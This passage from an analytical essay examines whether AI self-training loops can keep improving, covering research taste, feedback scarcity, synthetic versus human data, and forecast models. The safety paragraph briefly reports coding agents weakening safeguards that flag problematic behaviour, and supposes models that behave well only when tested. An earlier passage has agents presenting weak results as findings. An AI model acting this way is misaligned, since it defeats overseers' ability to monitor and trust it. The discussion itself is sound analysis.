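Research also requires judgments that no program can score, such as which question deserves a year of work or whether a result is interesting. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each paper's central question to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agents had written.

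The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original papers. They tested their ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

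So the agents could have collected much more outside data, and they made poor choices about what to collect. AI reviewers gave them useful criticism, including many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. None of the dozens of AI reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so a verifier can recognise a bad paper without helping the author to write a better one.

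Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. A second run of one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, so the result is stronger evidence of a gap in mid-2026 than of a permanent limit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use the first kind. Their main evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three also worked on, so the two sources are not independent. Still, we would expect a gap, because developers can automatically produce far more practice for tasks that a program can mark.

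Feedback on research taste could be scarce. For example, if a laboratory runs 100 research projects at a time and each takes three months, it finishes 400 a year. Learning whether each one succeeded gives it at most 400 bits of feedback, whereas a test suite can return 400 pass-or-fail results in minutes.

Peer review offers more verdicts, but they are noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If every paper had a correct verdict and the committees made independent mistakes, each would be wrong about 15% of the time. The committees may also share prejudices, and a model trained on their decisions would learn those too.

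Safety is harder still to check. Dangerous behaviour may be very rare, and if it occurs in one session in 10,000, the rare-item formula gives about 30,000 checked sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A capable model might also behave well only when it detects a test. And a check counts as outside data only as long as the models in the loop cannot change it. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

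If these differences persist, automated research will probably advance fastest on whatever a program can measure, such as training speed and benchmark scores. Progress on judging whether the resulting systems are safe could lag behind, which would be a serious problem even if research as a whole did not stall.

### Staying stable and making progress

A self-training loop may avoid decay without discovering anything. Bounded error, convergence and parity are all measured relative to a model's source, so a loop can meet any of these criteria by reproducing what people already know. The formulas for drift and bias don't give the amount of outside data needed for a new discovery.

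Harder discoveries require more data from experiments. Suppose the first improvement takes 1,000 experiments to find and each later one takes twice as many as the last. A laboratory that runs 1.1 million experiments a year finds ten improvements in its first year, an eleventh in its second, a twelfth in its fourth and a thirteenth in its eighth. Progress slows sharply even though the loop has not degenerated. To keep finding one improvement a year, the laboratory would have to double its number of experiments every year.

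Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff. This kind of scepticism does not depend on model collapse, so evidence that developers can prevent collapse does not refute it.

A loop can also make progress despite losing something. A model that forgets rare facts about medieval architecture may be no worse at speeding up training code. Losing whole approaches to a problem is more dangerous, since selection can only choose among the ideas that a system still produces. But loops have a backup that wild populations lack, because developers keep old models and the original human data and can restart from an earlier point if they notice the loss in time.

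### The remaining supply of human text

A self-training loop can learn a lot about algorithms from experiments, but very little about history, law or how people talk to each other. For those subjects it depends on human writing or new observations of the world. Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 5% of that stock, and a training set that size would reach the full stock after just over four doublings.

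Running out in this sense means the supply of text no longer grows as fast as developers would like. The existing text remains available, and reusing it in every generation still protects the variety it contains.

New web text increasingly mixes human and AI writing. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (August 2026) ran a sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026 through a detector of AI writing, and one in ten showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was 35%, according to Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, which adds that other studies have found different figures.

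If we count every flagged page as synthetic and every other page as human, about 65% of recent web text is outside data. When that share falls below one half, a model trained on an unfiltered, growing pool starts to learn more slowly than it would from the pool's real data alone. A crawl of new pages would therefore still improve an unbiased learner at close to the normal rate, though 65% is not far above the threshold.

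The estimate is rough. Detectors make mistakes, and because pages differ in length, the share of pages may differ from the share of words. Some flagged pages are human writing that a model edited, and these still carry human information. The sample covers English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and Pew Research Center notes that it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. Much professional writing is on those sites, so developers who pay for access may find a higher share of human writing.

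### A worked example with doubling synthetic data

A hypothetical self-training loop starts with one million synthetic documents of 1,000 tokens each. At every generation, developers replace the synthetic documents with twice as many new ones. They want to know how many outside documents each generation needs.

A learner that copies without bias needs no outside data to preserve overall diversity, because drift in a loop that keeps doubling from this size removes only 0.0002% of that diversity in total. If the learner's bias multiplies gaps by 1 + b, the loop needs more than b times as many outside documents as synthetic ones.

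| | At the start | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | 1 million | 1.02 billion | 1.05 trillion |
| Outside documents needed with no bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With b = 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.02 million | 1.05 billion |
| With b = 1% | 10,000 | 10.2 million | 10.5 billion |
| With b = 10% | 100,000 | 102 million | 105 billion |

With any bias, the amount of outside data needed doubles whenever the synthetic data does. The existing stock of 300 trillion tokens would fill 300 billion such documents. If developers reuse all of it in every generation, it is enough for 21 doublings when b is 10%, 24 when b is 1% and 28 when b is 0.1%, so a tenfold reduction in bias adds only three or four doublings. But the synthetic set would reach the size of Llama 3's training set after about 14 doublings, so even with a bias of 10%, the stock would last until the synthetic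 set was over a hundred times that size.

The damage from too little outside data builds up gradually. Suppose the developers add a fixed 10,000 outside documents every generation. With a bias of 1%, a gap grows by at most 22% over 20 generations. With a bias of 10%, it grows between six- and sevenfold. A loop that doubles its data each generation will run out of compute before a small bias does much damage. The danger is greater in loops that run many quick rounds without growing, such as a system that retrains itself every day.

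The example counts only the data needed to keep gaps from growing. If the pool keeps doubling, adding a fixed amount of new real data soon has almost no effect, as described earlier. Old text also contains no information about later events.

### How forecasts treat data

AI 2027, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes such a loop, in which a fictional company updates a model every day on data that the previous day's version generated. The company also filters the synthetic data, spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks, and trains the model on a growing set of scored tasks, so the loop is not closed. In the scenario, research taste is hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce, and a huge workforce of superhuman coders speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold. The scenario thus allows for the main weaknesses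 discussed here, although its authors had to guess how much each one matters.

The same team, the AI Futures Project, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* against the idea of strict speed limits on AI progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has studied self-improving systems for more than three decades, goes further, telling Der Spiegel (2026) that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. If experiments are the outside data that research needs, a limit on compute is also a limit on data, so the disagreement with the sceptics is partly about whether to call the limit compute or data.

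Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a more mathematical approach. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is above 1, progress could accelerate without new chips as AI systems improve their own software. Later work at Forethought uses a central value of about 1.2, within a wide range. Eth and Davidson consider the compute needed for experiments as an objection, but the basic model doesn't include outside data as a separate quantity.

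Two Epoch AI projects differ in how much weight they give data. The GATE model of automation and economic growth (2025) works mainly with compute, software efficiency and investment. A 2024 study of whether training runs can keep growing until 2030 counts data as one of four possible limits, along with electric power, chip production and delays in moving data between chips.

To illustrate the effect of a separate data term, we can add one to Forethought's model, though the result is not a forecast. Suppose research effort is the product of AI labour raised to the power a and experiments raised to the power 1 − a. AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If the number of useful experiments stays fixed, progress accelerates only when 1.2 × a is above 1.

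| Weight on experiments | 1.2 × a | Software progress with a fixed number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | Accelerates |
| 10% | 1.08 | Accelerates, but more slowly |
| 17% | 1.0 | Grows at a steady percentage rate |
| 50% | 0.6 | Keeps growing, at a falling percentage rate |

With equal weights, software efficiency grows in proportion to the cube of time, so it rises eightfold whenever the elapsed time doubles. Its percentage growth rate starts high and keeps falling. A fixed supply of outside data can therefore prevent explosive growth without halting progress.

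But the number of experiments need not stay fixed. If better software halves the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. When experiments grow in proportion to software efficiency, the data term has no effect and progress accelerates as in the original model. This holds if small experiments reliably predict results in the largest models. If researchers must test each idea on a model near the largest size they can train, every experiment takes a similar fraction of their chips, and better software lets them run bigger experiments rather than more of them.
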